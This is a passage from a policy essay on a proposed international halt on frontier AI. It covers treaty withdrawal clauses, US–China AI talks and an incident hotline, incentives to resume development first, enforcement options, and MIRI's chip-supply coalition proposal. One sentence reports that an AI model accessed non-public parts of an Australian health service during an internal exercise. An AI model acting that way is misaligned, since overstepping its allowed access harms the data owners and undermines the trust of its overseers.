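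A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a study Finke cites of 86 international agreements. It is also based on members noticing the outsider's construction on the first day. If they took two months to find out, they would still be bound for two months after the outsider was ready. This delay would be acceptable if they were far enough ahead, or if the outsider needed time to get its training working. If construction gets faster, the notice period would have to get shorter too.

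The calculation applies to a distant rival but not to a member that leaves. The United States and China already have large data centers, so either could plan its next training run during the four-month notice period and start the day it ended. Everyone else would have those four months to talk the country out of leaving, threaten it or prepare to follow. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

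Without such a clause, international law still lets a party leave in narrow circumstances, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider catching up is a likely case. However, negotiators who had discussed this danger would have foreseen it, which would make it harder for a party to leave on that basis. If they want it to be a ground for leaving, they should write it into the treaty.

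### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to halt it. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping America's lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

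On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks excluded American controls on chip exports. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry (2026) lists both as a single item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*.

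The channel could help when one country suspects the other of restarting, because officials could ask about a suspicious run before acting on a rumor. But as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June, during an internal exercise. If a model got into a Chinese government system in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and it is not clear that Washington would have to warn Beijing.

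Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process". Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), describes the talks as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Mutual interest is enough for exchanging warnings, since each side gains from receiving them, but ending a halt together would require each side to believe the other's reports about its own laboratories.

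Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Their dispute over advanced chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

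### Who gains from resuming first?

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead could grow or shrink before the two countries agree to a halt, and its size affects how much either country could gain by cheating.

Suppose the United States and China halt on the same day and progress equally fast when they are not halted. China resumes in secret, and the United States finds out three months later and restarts at once. An American lead of seven months would fall to four, and one that had already shrunk to three months would disappear. A small lead therefore makes each government more nervous about the other and gives inspectors less time to discover a violation.

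The terms of the halt also affect which country wants to end it. If both countries freeze at their present levels, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts and has more reason to want it to end. If the treaty instead sets a ceiling at the American level, China can catch up while American companies wait, and Washington will want to resume before that happens. Amodei wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but he also says America could slow down without giving up its lead. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a plan as a way to keep China in second place.

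No country gains from resuming first if the restart causes a disaster. A government that thinks a disaster is likely will wait, but one that thinks it unlikely may resume, so the unilateralist's curse applies to countries as well as companies. A withdrawal clause like the one in the Washington Naval Treaty could partly address this. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for every member two years later. Under a similar clause, a country that left an AI halt would get no legal head start, because its rivals would be free to resume on the same day. But the clause would also let one government end the halt for everyone.

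### Ways to keep a disagreement from ending the halt

Staged votes can help when countries agree on the direction but not on the speed. For example, they could vote on doubling the compute limit, examine the results, and vote again. A cautious government risks less by approving one step than by approving a full restart. A step-by-step approach didn't work for whaling. Japan repeatedly asked for a small quota for a few coastal towns, and the International Whaling Commission refused each time because many members objected to any commercial catch. Staged votes also can't satisfy a government that wants a permanent ban.

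If a few governments keep blocking an agreement that the rest support, the treaty could require only a smaller group's consent, as Finke suggests. Choosing that group is difficult. If the treaty were between NATO's 32 members and China, a three-quarters majority would be 25 of 33 votes. NATO could outvote China on every decision, including whether to lift the halt, so China would have little reason to join or stay. A better rule would require the consent of both the United States and China, plus a majority of the other members. This would protect the two countries most able to wreck the agreement, but either could still prolong the halt.

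If each country held a key needed to restart the other's data centers, secret restarts would be much harder. But a government could withhold its key to win a dispute over tariffs, so the treaty would need to list the permitted reasons for withholding a key and name someone to decide whether they apply. No country has agreed to such a system, and engineers would have to build it and convince both sides that it had no hidden bypass.

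Penalties are easier to write into a treaty than to use. The American threat to Japan's fishing rights worked at first, but by 1988 the United States had reserved those waters for its own fleet, so it had little left to threaten. When Norway resumed whaling in 1993, the Clinton administration formally found that Norway had undermined the moratorium but imposed no sanctions on its ally. Penalties that begin automatically when inspectors find a violation would be more believable. Even so, the United States and China each know that the other can badly damage its economy in return.

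The countries could also resume through one joint project. This is the only one of these remedies that would let both resume without racing, because neither would gain an advantage by going first. The project's managers could slow down for safety work without worrying that a competitor would overtake them. Finke points out that the project would still need rules for when to stop and restart, would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and could become powerful compared with any single member. Two governments that left chip controls out of their talks on an incident hotline are far from ready to share a laboratory.

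### Can a coalition hold without everyone?

Members may also worry that a country outside the treaty will overtake them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose draft agreement has a Council of two, argues in a post on LessWrong that a coalition can prevent this if it controls the supply of AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the memory the chips need. An outsider that couldn't buy new chips would also gradually lose its old ones as they wore out.

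Under the team's proposal, the coalition would offer outside countries supervised access to its computers if they joined. Countries that refused would face a ban on selling AI services to members and, if they pursued superintelligence, eventual sabotage. Members would have to forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, to stop companies from moving their laboratories abroad.

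Critics object that a halt with gaps could be worse than none, because careful countries would stop while reckless ones continued. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that one uncautious project could cancel out everyone else's restraint, that even a few emigrating researchers could help an outsider disproportionately, and that better algorithms would reduce the number of chips an outsider needed. But it argues that a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome its disadvantage. That estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve, and AI systems already help researchers to improve them.

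The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is an awkward example, since it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but the team says it could not survive a similar one with superintelligence.

The coalition argument is fairly convincing for a small country with few chips. It is much less convincing in the most important case, a disagreement involving the United States or China, because the coalition needs both. Under the MIRI draft, a country that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters, and other countries may still act against it afterwards if it races toward superintelligence. The coalition could probably impose this on a medium-sized member. If China left, it would keep a large stock of chips and an industry that is trying to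 reproduce every step of the supply chain. If the United States left, the coalition would lose the companies that design most of the chips. Neither country would be likely to disable its own data centers to comply with a treaty it had just left.
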